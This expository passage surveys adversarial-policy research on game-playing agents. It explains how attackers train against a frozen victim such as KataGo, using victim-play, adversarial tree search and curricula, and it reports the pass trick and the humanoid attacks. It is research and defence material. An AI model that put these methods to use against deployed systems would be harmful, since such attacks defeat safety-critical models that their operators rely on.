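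In a more general version of the procedure that Karthikeyan and Pant use, each response may fall short of the best one by an amount $\epsilon_k$, provided that $\epsilon_k$ shrinks to zero over the rounds. The weight on each new response may also vary, as long as the weights shrink to zero but their sum grows without limit. The first condition is very demanding in a large game, because a best response must exploit every weakness in the opponent's average policy, including weaknesses that show up only after moves nobody has made for a million games. If the search keeps missing the same weakness, $\epsilon_k$ does not shrink to zero and the proof no longer applies. The theorem therefore assumes a reliable way of finding weaknesses, which self-play was supposed to provide.

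Karthikeyan and Pant describe several ways in which real training falls short. Computing time is limited, so researchers stop each search for a best response early, which leaves the policy undertrained. Reinforcement learning also tends to settle on one way of acting even when several would be good. The resulting policy often fits recent opponents too closely and neglects earlier ones. Even in a game without cycles, learning can stall at a policy that no small change improves.

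### Positions that neither copy enters

A game with two decisions can show how a weakness can survive. Player 1 either ends the game at once, for a payoff of 0, or makes an odd-looking move that player 2 must answer. The correct reply gives player 1 a payoff of −1, and the wrong reply gives +1. Player 2's payoff is always the negative of player 1's.

Let $p$ be the probability that player 1 makes the odd move and $q$ the probability that player 2 then replies wrongly. Player 1's average payoff is

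$$u_1 = p\,\big[q-(1-q)\big] = p\,(2q-1)$$

Suppose that early in training player 2 replies wrongly 30 per cent of the time. The odd move then earns player 1 an average of −0.4, so player 1 learns to end the game instead. This is sensible, but it weakens player 2's incentive to learn the correct reply. Player 2's payoff is $-p(2q-1)$, which changes with $q$ at the rate $-2p$, so the incentive is proportional to how often the odd move occurs. When $p$ falls from 0.5 to 0.001, the incentive becomes 500 times weaker, and at $p=0$ it disappears.

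Nothing then keeps $q$ at its current value. If a neural network chooses the replies, the same parameters determine its moves in every position, so training on common positions also changes its reply to the odd move. Suppose these changes raise $q$ to 0.8.

| Chance of a wrong reply ($q$) | Score in self-play | Payoff to an opponent who makes the odd move | Exploitability of player 2 |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
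| 0.1 | 0 | −0.8 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The self-play score is 0 in every row, and so is the score against any outside opponent who also ends the game at once. The scores differ only against an opponent who makes the odd move. A policy can also be unexploitable without being correct. The player in the middle row gets the reply wrong 40 per cent of the time, but the odd move still loses on average.

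Fictitious play would fix the fault in the last row. Player 1's best response to $q=0.8$ is to make the odd move, and once that move is part of player 1's average, player 2's best response is to reply correctly. If player 2's average came from ten rounds, six more rounds of correct replies would bring $q$ down to 0.5, where the odd move earns nothing.

Ordinary self-play would probably fix it too, provided that player 1 occasionally tried moves at random. Even if player 1 tried the odd move in only one game in a thousand, it would win 80 per cent of those games, so it would make the move more often and player 2 would relearn the reply. Random trials work much less well when a weakness takes a long sequence of moves to exploit. If an attack needs ten unusual moves in a row and the agent makes each with a probability of 5 per cent, the whole sequence occurs about once in ten trillion games.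 Partial attempts don't help if the attacker loses whenever it stops halfway. Self-play should therefore remove weaknesses that take only a few moves to exploit but leave those that need long sequences, which fits Wang and colleagues' expectation that it finds the easy exploits.

Nearly every game of Go soon reaches a position the program has never seen, because there are so many possible positions. Strong programs usually handle these positions well because what they learned elsewhere carries over. They make mistakes when a new position resembles familiar ones but needs a different response. Self-play would have corrected these mistakes if such positions had come up often, but strong players may have good reasons to avoid them.

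### Learning in circles

An agent can also correct a weakness and later acquire it again. In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that trains only against its latest copy goes from rock to paper, then to scissors and back to rock. Each new policy wins every game against the previous version, which would look like constant progress, but the agent is no harder to beat than when it started.

Most games combine such cycles with ordinary differences in skill. A simple model gives each player a skill level $s$ and a style, which is rock, paper or scissors:

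$$u(A,B) = s_A - s_B + c\,r(A,B)$$

Here $r(A,B)$ is 1 if A's style beats B's, −1 if it loses and 0 if the two are the same, and $c$ is the advantage that a winning style gives. Suppose $c$ is 0.3 and the same amount of training could either raise the agent's skill by 0.05 or switch it to the style that beats its current one. Switching gains six times as much against the latest copy. After three switches, the agent is back at its original style and skill, although it beat its predecessor by 0.3 each time. A player can also lose to someone less skilled. If A leads B by 0.2 in skill but has the losing style, B wins by 0.1 on average.

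If $c$ were 0 in this model, the game would be transitive, meaning that a player who beats B would also beat everyone B beats. Training would then always be best spent on skill, and beating the latest copy would be real progress. Wang and colleagues cite Balduzzi and colleagues' *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games* (2019) for the point that self-play may not converge in non-transitive games. Whether self-play leaves gaps therefore depends largely on how large $c$ is in the games people care about.

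*Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (Czarnecki and colleagues, 2020) argues, in Wang and colleagues' summary, that real-world games like Go become increasingly transitive as players get better. A spinning top is wide in the middle and narrows towards the top, with height standing for skill and width for the amount of cycling. In the simple model, $c$ would shrink as $s$ grows. Self-play might cycle among mediocre policies for a while, but a program that got past them would then improve steadily, and the more skilled player would usually win its matches with others.

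The program that beats KataGo and loses to amateurs seems to contradict this, because KataGo beats professionals, who beat amateurs. Wang and colleagues deliberately looked for this kind of cycle, because an adversary that simply played better Go than KataGo would not have shown that KataGo had a specific weakness. They present the cycle as evidence that non-transitivity remains significant even at KataGo's level.

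How strongly one such cycle counts against Czarnecki and colleagues' claim depends on what the claim covers. Imagine a champion who always beats an amateur, an amateur who always beats an adversary, and an adversary who wins 95 per cent of its games against the champion. If a win scores 1 and a loss −1, their average scores are 0.05, 0 and −0.05. A ranking based on these averages would predict three close matches, but all three are one-sided. Now replace the single amateur with 99 equally good ones. The champion averages about 0.98 and the adversary about −0.98, and the ranking correctly predicts the result whenever either of them plays an amateur. It fails only when they play each other. The same game now looks much more transitive because almost all the players in the sample are amateurs.

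The spinning-top claim can therefore still describe how typical players compare, despite the KataGo result, because ratings predict most Go games well. The result is much stronger evidence against inferring from the claim that a superhuman program must be safe against weaker players. An adversary is very unlike a typical player because it was trained to beat one particular agent.

It is also somewhat unclear where the top is. Cycles must disappear at perfect play, because an equilibrium policy doesn't lose on average to anyone in a game that is fair to both sides. The claim is informative only if cycles become small well below that level. KataGo is far above the best humans, but nobody knows how far it is below perfect play, so a defender could reply that it has not yet reached the narrow part. This reply would save the claim but remove most of its practical use, because developers could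 no longer infer from a program's superhuman results that it was past the cycles.

A cycle among finished players also doesn't show that training itself cycled. KataGo's weakness could have arisen without cycling if self-play never produced an opponent like the adversary. The weakness would then be more like the neglected reply in the two-decision game than the endless switching in rock-paper-scissors.

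### Relying on an opponent's habits

Agents can also learn the wrong lesson from positions they see all the time. The clearest example is Pong, the Atari game in which two players move paddles up and down to return a ball. The computer opponent constantly moves its paddle towards the height of the ball. An agent can therefore use the other paddle to tell where the ball is, with almost no loss in performance as long as it plays this opponent.

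*Architecting and Visualizing Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2021) describes agents trained against a hand-written opponent that always followed the ball. After about 6,000 rounds of training, they often reached the winning score of 21. Against a person, or a hand-written opponent that followed the ball only part of the time, they did no better than random moves. The paper suggests that the agents had been using the opponent's paddle to help locate the ball.

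Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found more direct evidence in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*. They built agents that turn the screen into a list of objects and distances, then choose moves with a decision tree that a person can read. The tree for Pong relied on the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball. The researchers found that the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle were more than 99 per cent correlated. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the opponent's paddle may even have been the more reliable signal.

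Delfosse and colleagues then made the opponent's paddle invisible while it went on playing as before. Both the readable agents and conventional neural network agents fell to the level of random play. A standard tool for explaining neural networks, which maps the parts of the screen that influence a decision, had not revealed this weakness. Its maps had highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect for a sensible player. When the researchers removed the opponent from the readable agents' list of objects and retrained them, the agents learned to play well whether or not the opponent was visible.

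Hiding the paddle removes information from the screen, so a drop in score might seem unsurprising. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using a "lazy" opponent, which stays still while the ball travels towards the agent and otherwise plays normally. Everything remains visible, and the opponent gains no new ability. The scores below are the agent's points minus the opponent's, and range from −21 to 21. The last column, calculated from the published scores, gives the change in each player's lead over random play, which scores −20.6 in both versions.

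| Player | Usual opponent | Lazy opponent | Change in lead over random play |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DQN | 19 | −15 | −86% |
| MDQN | 20 | −16 | −89% |
| i-DQN | 19 | −18 | −93% |
| C51 | 5 | −13 | −70% |
| PPO | 18 | −15 | −85% |
| IMPALA | 9 | 6 | −10% |
| People | −15.2 | −12.2 | +55% |

The first six rows show reinforcement learning algorithms, all trained only against the usual opponent. Five of them went from winning to losing heavily. The people had practised for only 10 to 15 minutes and were poor players, so the agents' scores after the collapse about matched the people's ordinary scores. The margins of error on the people's two scores overlap widely, so their improvement is uncertain, but they clearly did not collapse.

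IMPALA was an exception and held up. Being a weaker player that had adapted less to its opponent doesn't seem to explain this, because C51 was weaker still and collapsed. Blüml and colleagues suggest that IMPALA's way of collecting data and its smoother updates may have helped, but they didn't test either idea. What an agent sees also matters. Two PPO agents that received simplified images showing only the objects still won comfortably, though their scores fell from 18 and 19 to 12. Those images included the opponent's paddle, so agents that can see the paddle don't inevitably learn to rely on it.

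The researchers changed other Atari games too, usually to make them easier. In Freeway, a chicken has to cross a busy road, and one variant stops all the cars. People doubled their score, from about 18 crossings to 36. DQN went from 27 crossings to none, although IMPALA improved slightly. In Boxing, colouring the player's boxer red cut PPO's score from 99 to −1. The new colour doesn't change the rules, the payoffs or the opponent, so this is a failure of context invariance in the strictest sense.

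Other results are harder to interpret. In Kangaroo, where a mother kangaroo climbs past monkeys to rescue her child, PPO scored 13,525 in the ordinary game and 0 in a version without the monkeys and their coconuts. According to Delfosse and colleagues, punching monkeys earns more points than the rescue. The agent had correctly learned what the score rewarded, and the change removed that source of points. Blüml and colleagues chose the 15 variants for their comparison with people partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison doesn't measure how often a randomly chosen change would cause a failure. It is still good evidence that agents fail at changes people find easy.

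Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in a larger set of tests. In *JAXtari*, they rebuilt many Atari games so that researchers can alter them easily, and tested PPO agents on modified versions of 15 of them. Most changes lowered the agents' scores, including some that made the games simpler. They also warn that some modifications change the best strategy, as in Kangaroo, so the scores before and after are hard to compare.

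These agents trained against Pong's scripted computer opponent, not by self-play. In self-play, a shortcut that relies on an opponent's temporary habit stops working when the habit disappears. But copies of one agent share habits that can last throughout training. If every copy keeps its paddle moving, an agent that depends on a moving paddle loses no reward for doing so.

### Taking legal moves away

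The lazy opponent in Pong plays differently under the same rules. Kujur (2026), in *When Actions Disappear*, instead restricted the actions available to self-play agents. An attacking program learned which legal action to take away from a victim in each situation to reduce the victim's winnings. The experiments used small poker games and two grid-based games.

The damage was large, and it depended on which actions the attacker removed. In Leduc poker, a simplified version with six cards and two rounds of betting, the victim lost 2.32 chips a hand under the learned attack, compared with 1.03 when actions were removed at random in the same number of situations. In one of the grid games, a player tries to reach a goal while an opponent tries to intercept it. Removing the move "up" everywhere made no difference, because the player learned to go around. When the attacker chose which move to remove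 in each position, the player's average score fell from 0.70 to −0.58.

Kujur describes the agents as brittle, but removing actions also makes the game itself worse for the victim. The effect is easy to see in Kuhn poker, which has a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and there can be a single bet of one more chip. The victim has two options at each decision, so removing one leaves it no choice. The attacker learned to make the victim

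- check with the jack, and then call if the opponent bets;
- bet with the queen;
- check with the king, and then fold if the opponent bets.

A victim forced to call with the worst card and fold the best one will lose however well it has learned the game. The best opponent against it bets whenever the victim checks. When the victim bets with the queen, this opponent calls with the king and folds the jack. Over the six equally likely deals, the victim's results are −2 and −2 with the jack, +1 and −2 with the queen, and −1 and −1 with the king, for an average loss of 7/6, or about 1.17 chips a hand. Kujur's victim lost 0.98, probably a little less because its opponent was still trying random moves. None of this loss is evidence of brittleness, since the victim had no decisions left to make.

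In larger games the victim usually keeps some choice, and the loss could have two parts. If $v$ is the value of the original game to the victim, $v_M$ its value after the removals and $u$ what the victim actually earns, then

$$v-u = (v-v_M) + (v_M-u)$$

The first part is the harm that even a perfect player would suffer, and only the second reflects a failure to play the altered game well. Kujur reports what victims earned but not $v_M$, so the two cannot be separated. The timing of the removals does give some indication of what was happening in Leduc poker:

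| When the removals applied | Victim's average result, in chips a hand |
|---|---:|
| Never | +0.05 |
| Only in the final test | −0.58 |
| During further training and the test | −2.65 |
| During training from scratch and the test | −2.71 |

The victim did much worse after training with some of its options removed than when they were removed only for the final test. In that test, the opponent still played as if the victim had all its options. When training continued, the opponent trained too and could learn to exploit the missing options, which probably accounts for much of the extra loss. An agent trained from scratch without those options lost as much as one that had first learned the ordinary game, so habits from ordinary self-play are unlikely to explain the larger losses.

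## How an adversarial policy is trained

An adversarial policy makes only legal moves and leaves the victim all its options, so any weakness it finds exists in the ordinary game. Kujur's attacker, by contrast, wins partly by changing the game. Training an adversarial policy takes little more than standard reinforcement learning, provided the victim stays the same while the adversary learns.

### Attacking simulated humanoids

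In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues attacked agents that control simulated bodies in contact sports. In You Shall Not Pass, a humanoid runner tries to reach a finish line and a humanoid blocker tries to stop it. Kick and Defend is a penalty shootout, and in Sumo the last player standing wins. Each agent senses the position, speed and contact forces of its own joints, and the position of its opponent's joints. Another team had trained the victims by self-play against randomly chosen past versions of their opponents, for 680 million to 1.36 billion time steps. The victims could beat a range of opponents, unlike the laser tag agents, whose skill depended on a familiar partner.

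The attackers froze the victim, so its policy stayed the same throughout the adversary's training. If $T$ gives the probability of each next state after both players act, the adversary then faces a game with only one player:

$$T_\alpha(s,a_\alpha)=T(s,a_\alpha,a_\nu),\qquad a_\nu\sim\pi_\nu(\cdot\mid s)$$

Here $s$ is the state of the game, $a_\alpha$ is the adversary's action, and $a_\nu$ is the victim's action, drawn from its fixed policy $\pi_\nu$. Because this policy never changes, the victim can be treated as part of the environment, and standard reinforcement learning algorithms work. The adversary received a reward only at the end of each game, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training lasted 20 million time steps, less than 3 per cent of the victim's total, and took about eight hours on four processor cores.

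In You Shall Not Pass, the adversary won 86 per cent of its games without standing up. It dropped to the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without touching it. To check that the runner's perception was at fault, the researchers masked the adversary's position, replacing it in the runner's input with a fixed value typical of the start of a game.

| Blocker | Wins against the ordinary runner | Wins against the masked runner |
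|---|---:|---:|
| Normal | 47% | 78% |
| Adversarial | 86% | about 1% |

A runner that couldn't see its opponent did worse against the normal blocker, as expected, but the adversary's attack almost completely stopped working on it. An ideal reasoner never does worse on average with more information, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help. The ordinary runner must therefore have learned to use its opponent's position in a way that helps against normal blockers but fails badly against the adversary.

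Strange behaviour alone doesn't explain the adversary's success. Opponents that moved at random or lay limp won less than 1 per cent of games in You Shall Not Pass and Sumo, though they won as many as 30 to 50 per cent in Kick and Defend. Gleave and colleagues also recorded the activity inside the victims' networks and estimated how likely it would be with a normal opponent. The adversary produced the least likely activity, but an opponent that moved at random came close. Unusual activity is therefore not enough to make the runner fall, and the adversary's training selected the postures that did so from among many odd ones.

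The attack was less reliable in Sumo, where an adversary that falls over loses at once. The adversary learned to kneel in the middle of the ring. One victim fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it, but against two other victims the adversary won only 62 and 45 per cent of games, less than a normal opponent did. The attack did much worse when the wrestlers had four-legged bodies. Gleave and colleagues attribute this to the adversary controlling less of the victim's input, since 15 numbers describe the position of a four-legged opponent's joints, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But a four-legged body is also harder to topple, so this comparison can't show that the amount of input made the difference.

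### How AlphaZero-style programs choose a move

Random play almost never beats a strong Go program, and a game can last several hundred moves, so an adversary that learned only from wins and losses would get very little useful feedback. Wang and colleagues therefore built their adversary from the same parts as KataGo, the program they attacked. KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a 2018 program that mastered chess, shogi and Go through self-play.

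A neural network examines the board and produces two main outputs. The policy output gives a probability for each possible next move, and the value output estimates the chance of winning. KataGo can choose its moves from the policy output alone, and Wang and colleagues estimate that it then plays like a weak professional. Normally it also uses Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of possible continuations, one position per visit. Each visit starts from the current board and works down the tree. Whenever it is the program's own turn, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest

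$$\bar V(c)+\alpha\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(x)}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $\bar V(c)$ is the average value of the positions examined so far after move $c$, and $P(c)$ is the probability that the policy output gives to $c$. The search has examined $N(x)$ positions beyond the current one, $N(c)$ of them through $c$, and $\alpha$ is a constant. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions so far, while the second favours moves with a high $P(c)$ that the search has explored little.

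Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the search has examined 100 positions, 80 of them through move A and 20 through move B. A has an average value of 0.60 and a policy probability of 0.7, so its total is 0.60 + 0.7 × 10/81, or about 0.686. B has an average value of 0.55 and a policy probability of 0.3, so its total is 0.55 + 0.3 × 10/21, or about 0.693. The search therefore explores B next, even though A has the higher average value. When the search reaches its visit limit, the program favours the move it has explored most.

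This is how search corrects the network's mistakes, but which moves it tries still depends on the network's output. Suppose the policy output gives a third move, C, a probability of only 0.001, and the search gives it a starting value of 0.50. Its total after 100 visits is 0.51. If the averages for A and B stay the same, the search will not try C until it has made more than 10,000 visits. If C is the only move that saves the game, a program limited to fewer visits will miss it.

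On the opponent's turns, the search reverses the signs of its value estimates and follows the moves that look best for the opponent. It evaluates those moves with KataGo's own network, which is reasonable in self-play because the opponent has the same network. KataGo then trains on these games, so that its policy output predicts the move the search chose and its value output predicts who won.

### Playing against a frozen KataGo

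To attack KataGo, Wang and colleagues kept this training procedure but replaced one of the two players with a frozen copy of KataGo, an arrangement they call victim-play. The adversary learns only from positions where it is its turn to move, whereas a program in self-play can learn from both sides' moves because it makes them all. Learning from the victim's turns as well would teach the adversary to imitate KataGo rather than exploit it.

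The search also needed to change. An ordinary search assumes the opponent will reply as the searcher would, so it misses traps that work only because the victim replies badly. In the two-decision game from the previous section, a search that assumes the correct reply rejects player 1's odd-looking move. A search that samples replies from player 2's actual policy, which is wrong 80 per cent of the time, finds that the move earns 0.6 on average and chooses it.

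The remedy, adversarial Monte Carlo tree search (A-MCTS), chooses the adversary's moves as ordinary MCTS does but uses the victim's network to predict the victim's replies. Wang and colleagues tried three versions, which differ in how accurately they predict those replies.

| Version | How it predicts a reply | Network evaluations per reply |
|---|---|---|
| A-MCTS-S | Draws from the victim's policy output | 1 |
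| A-MCTS-S++ | Averages that output over rotated and reflected boards, as KataGo does | Up to 8 |
| A-MCTS-R | Runs the victim's own search | As many as the victim's visits |

A-MCTS-S, the version that needs the least compute, models the victim accurately when the victim plays without search, except that it leaves out the averaging. When the victim does search, A-MCTS-S underestimates it. In some games that the adversary lost, it could have captured a large group of stones but delayed because its model of KataGo predicted that KataGo would not defend. The real KataGo looked further ahead and defended the group.

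A-MCTS-R can prevent such mistakes, but it requires a great deal of computation. An adversary that makes 600 visits a move against a victim that makes 4,096 would need about 2.5 million evaluations per move. Simulating the victim with fewer visits is often enough, though. The researchers took five positions in which the adversary had made a mistake that lost it a won game against KataGo with a million visits. A-MCTS-R chose correctly in two of them when it gave the simulated victim 10 visits, in three with 100, in four with 10,000 and in all five with 100,000. They also suggested training a separate network to predict the moves that KataGo makes after searching, which would take no more computation per prediction than A-MCTS-S.

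The researchers started the adversary's network with random weights because the rules they had set did not allow access to KataGo's weights, so they could not copy them. They also expected a random start to encourage the adversary to look for weaknesses, whereas a copy of KataGo might just become a stronger Go player. The starting point does seem to influence which weakness an adversary finds. One adversary that started from an early KataGo network learned a trick that worked only because of a patch the researchers had added to KataGo, and it lost to the unpatched version.

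A random network loses nearly every game against a strong opponent, so it would learn almost nothing at first from wins and losses alone. KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict other facts, such as which player will own each point at the end, and the network can learn these even from games it loses. The researchers also used a curriculum, training the adversary against increasingly strong opponents. KataGo's developers have published networks from its whole training history, so the adversary could start against an early, weak one and move to the next when it won more than half its games.

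The longer of the two main curricula had 28 stages. The adversary played 11 successive networks without search, and then the last of them with search, starting at 2 visits a move and doubling at each stage to 131,072. For most of the stages with search, it had to win three-quarters of its games before moving on. It played about a million games, less than 2 per cent as many as KataGo's training used, but its training took 14 per cent as much computing because the victim's search made the later stages computationally intensive.

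### What counts as an attack

A copy of KataGo that trained for longer or searched more deeply would also beat the original. Wang and colleagues therefore set out in advance a threat model, which describes what the attacker may do, and how to tell an exploit from better play.

Wang and colleagues' attacker can place stones or pass, like any player. It can also run KataGo's network on any position and read the outputs, as anyone with a copy of the program can, but it cannot read the network's weights. The adversaries trained by Gleave and colleagues could only observe the victim's actions. Earlier attacks on reinforcement learning agents mostly altered the victim's observations directly. In a 2022 attack more similar to Wang and colleagues' own, Lan and colleagues added two moves to a Go board and found that KataGo then played poorly when searching with fewer than 50 visits. Wang and colleagues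 consider this unrealistic, because an attacker who could force moves on KataGo would have easier ways to win, such as making it resign.

An attacker who can read a network's output probabilities can sometimes exploit it without training an adversary. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attacks on models that generate sequences of moves. In one of these attacks, the attacker always chooses the legal move after which the model gives the highest probability to an illegal reply. The attack succeeds if the model makes a single illegal move, which is an easier goal than winning at Go.

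A general-purpose rival to KataGo should need a similar amount of computing to train, so an adversary that needs far less has probably found an exploit. An adversary that tricks KataGo into passing too early needed only 0.13 per cent as much computing as KataGo's own training. The adversary from the long curriculum used 14 per cent, which is weaker evidence of an exploit, although an earlier version used 7.6 per cent and was nearly as successful. Low computing use isn't conclusive by itself, because a more efficient training method might also produce a better Go player with less computing.

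The other mark is the cycle described earlier, in which a third player loses to the victim but beats the adversary. A novice on the research team beat the long-curriculum adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points. *Human games*, a page of the team's game records, shows the same novice beating the passing adversary by more than 250 points in each of two games. The adversaries were at a disadvantage in these games because they used KataGo's network to predict the novice's replies. The researchers doubt that a better model of the novice would have helped much, because the adversaries often struggled even against other versions of KataGo.

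Gleave and colleagues present a similar third player, a masked runner that can't see its opponent. It does worse than the ordinary runner against normal blockers but beats the adversary that the ordinary runner loses to. This isn't strictly a cycle, because the two runners never play each other. But it likewise shows that the adversary has not become good at blocking, since it loses almost every game to the masked runner.

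### A lower bound on exploitability

Training an adversary against a frozen victim is an attempt to find a best response, so the adversary's results can be used to estimate the victim's exploitability. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Bard and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a general method of measurement. The method trains an approximate best response using AlphaZero-style search and access to the victim's policy. In games with hidden cards, the search also uses that policy to infer from the victim's bets which hands it probably holds.

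Such a response may fall short of the best one, so it gives only a lower bound. Suppose a win scores 1 and a loss −1, and the players take each colour equally often, so that the value of Go is 0. An adversary that wins a share $w$ of its games then shows that

$$\text{exploitability}\ \ge\ 2w-1$$

The bound is close to the true figure only if the adversary was trained well. Researchers can check this in small games by computing the exact best response. Timbers and colleagues did so for policies near equilibrium in seven small games, and their trained responses earned between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent as much as the exact ones. This is good evidence for the method, but there are far more places in Go where a learner could miss a weakness.

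Their results in Go show how far the lower bound can fall below a victim's true exploitability. They attacked two versions of AlphaZero, each searching 800 positions a move, and won roughly 20 per cent of games against one and 40 per cent against the other. A copy of either victim would win half its games against the original, so these results do not prove that the victims were exploitable. The researchers then added a curriculum that raised the victim's search in steps from 1 position to 800, and the win rate rose to around 90 per cent. The victims were no weaker than before, so the increase came from a better attacker. Wang and colleagues read the published graph more cautiously, as 90 per cent against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent when it searched 800 positions, which gives a lower bound of 0.3 at full search.

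Timbers and colleagues also conclude from the earlier results that the better player may be less robust. The version that lost 40 per cent of its games to the attack had won about 77 per cent of its games against the other version. This is a sensible warning for developers who choose between programs by having them play each other, but the figures support it only weakly. The attacks on both versions missed most of the weaknesses, and a better attack might reverse which version looks more robust.

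In poker, an older and simpler method sometimes won more. Against Slumbot, a strong program for two-player no-limit Texas hold'em, the new method won 1.26 big blinds per hand (a big blind is the larger of the two compulsory bets). An earlier attack, which looks only a short way ahead and uses a hand-written estimate of what its cards are worth, won 4.02 per hand when restricted to checking or calling until the third betting round. The two attacks faced slightly different versions of Slumbot, so the comparison isn't exact, but it suggests that 1.26 greatly understates how much Slumbot can be made to lose.

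A failed attack is therefore weak evidence of robustness. In Sumo, a normal opponent beat the two most resistant victims more often than the adversary did, so the adversary was clearly far from a best response to either of them. In You Shall Not Pass, the two roles differ and nobody knows the value of the game, so the adversary's 86 per cent win rate can't be converted into a figure for the runner alone. It does show that the runner and the normal blocker were not in equilibrium, since the blocker could have done much better by changing its policy.

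Training one opponent also tends to reveal one weakness at a time. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (Samvelyan, 2024) searches for many in a different way. Its method divides a video-game football pitch into 160 cells by ball position and stores difficult situations for each cell. It then repeatedly alters a stored situation and keeps the new version if the agent does worse in it relative to a reference player. This produces a map of the agent's weaknesses without training an adversary. However, a trained adversary has to create such situations through legal play, while this search sets them up directly, so it doesn't show that an opponent could bring them about.

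### Whether a frozen victim is a fair test

KataGo played its adversary about a million times, counting all the versions in the curriculum, and never learned from a defeat, whereas a person who lost to a trick would watch for it in the next game. One could reasonably object that anyone would look brittle under these conditions. Wang and colleagues note a milder form of this imbalance on public Go servers, where people can play a program repeatedly and adjust to it while the program stays the same. They describe these people as, in a sense, running adversarial attacks on the programs.

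The objection is a good reason to be careful when comparing programs with people. Nobody has let an opponent practise a million times against a professional whose memory was erased after every game, and such an opponent might well find a weakness. The experiments can show that KataGo has a serious weakness, but not whether a person treated the same way would have one too.

A policy can be robust without learning between games, however. An equilibrium policy in a two-player zero-sum game guarantees the same minimum expected result however long an opponent practises against it, so freezing the victim is the right way to test whether training has produced such a policy. A good player should also avoid some traps the first time it sees them. The Go expert on the research team judged that even someone with a few months' experience might have found the moves that would have saved KataGo in one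 game it lost.

Frozen agents are also worth testing because, as Gleave and colleagues point out, developers of safety-critical systems usually test a model and then freeze it so that further training can't introduce new faults. An attacker with a copy of such a system can practise against it privately, and the deployed version won't learn from those games.

A victim that learns from one attack may still be vulnerable to the next. Lauffer and colleagues define attacks on fixed and learning victims with almost the same equations, which differ only in whether the victim also adjusts its policy. Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against its adversary, which cut the adversary's wins from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent. A runner trained only against the adversary lost its ability to play the normal blocker. One that met either opponent at random kept more of that ability, although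 the normal blocker's wins still rose from 48 to 57 per cent. The researchers then froze both runners and repeated the attack, and the new adversaries won at least as often as the original had. They won by tripping the runner, since falling into strange postures no longer worked.

That training used the same procedure as the attack, with its 20 million time steps, whereas a person might need only a game or two. In the LessWrong forum discussion *human beats sota go ai by learning an adversarial policy*, one commenter considers whether language models, which can learn from a few examples, are a counterexample to the slow learning of programs like KataGo. The commenter would count such a model only if it reached superhuman strength at Go and also recovered quickly from attacks. A model like that would be much harder to exploit with a single trick. But a rule for adapting between games is also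 a policy, over a series of games, and an attacker could train against it.

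## The attacks that beat KataGo and other Go programs

KataGo does not learn between games, so a trick that beats it once can beat it again. Wang and colleagues found two such tricks. The first gets KataGo to end the game while it is behind on points, and the second gets it to lose a very large group of stones.

### The rules of Go

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the intersections of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones never move, but players can capture them. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the whole group and takes it off the board. If a group of 60 stones has two liberties left, the opponent therefore needs only two more moves to capture it.

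A group that encloses two separate empty points is normally permanently safe, because the opponent cannot fill both at once. A group that can no longer avoid capture is "dead", even while its stones are still on the board. Experienced players rarely play the extra moves needed to capture a dead group.

A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and two passes in a row end the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, which many Go programs use, players score a point for each of their stones on the board and for each empty point that connects only to their own stones. White also receives a bonus for moving second, which was 6.5 points in most of these experiments.

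People score a little differently, because they first agree which stones are dead and remove them. Suppose White has walled off an area of 41 points that contains one hopeless black stone. Two people would remove the stone and give White all 41 points. Under the computer rules, the 40 empty points connect to both colours and count for nobody, while Black gets a point for the stone. White can avoid this 42-point swing by capturing the stone before passing. (The version that Wang and colleagues used does remove some dead stones automatically, but only from areas so tightly enclosed that their owner could pass forever without losing them.)

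### Tricking KataGo into passing

In the pass attack, the adversary secures one corner of the board and leaves stones scattered through the rest, which KataGo dominates. KataGo passes as though it had already won, and the adversary then passes too, which ends the game. The adversary's corner counts in full, and its scattered stones keep most of KataGo's territory from counting. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, after training with 0.13 per cent of the computing used to train KataGo.

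Wang and colleagues examined another 250 games in detail. KataGo passed and lost in 247 of them, and won the three in which it didn't pass. After its final move, it always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5 per cent, and its predicted winning margin averaged 134.5 points, but it was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points. The adversary's much smaller network predicted that the adversary would win 98.6 per cent of the time, almost exactly the true figure. Neural networks can evidently judge these positions if they train on them, which supports the researchers' guess that KataGo's self-play had included very few games like these.

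Even crude versions of the trick sometimes worked. A hand-written program that placed stones at random around the edge won 45 per cent of its games as White against KataGo playing without search. An earlier KataGo network, from about a quarter of the way through training, lost every game to an opponent that chose legal moves at random. A little search stopped these attacks. The hand-written programs did badly once KataGo examined four positions a move, and the trained adversary could not win when KataGo examined 32 or more.

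Many people would object that KataGo had won these games by any human standard. A human opponent would have agreed that the scattered stones were dead. KataGo also has optional settings for playing people, including one that makes it more likely to pass when the game seems to be over, so perhaps its passing only reflected human custom.

Wang and colleagues reply that those settings were switched off. KataGo trained under many variants of the rules, and its network receives the current variant as an input. Its developer, David Wu, estimated that the variant in these games made up between a few per cent and 20 per cent of the training data, depending on how strictly one counts. KataGo therefore lost under rules that it had trained on and been given as input. This answers the objection if the question is whether training on a set of payoffs produced a strategy that suits them. But we still learn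 very little from the attack about how well KataGo surrounds and captures stones, which is what most people mean by playing Go well.

To get past the dispute, the researchers patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had any legal move outside its own completely secure territory. The pass adversary then lost all 1,600 test games. The patched program was about as strong as the original, winning 456 of 1,000 games against it when neither used search and 461 of 1,000 when each used 2,048 visits.

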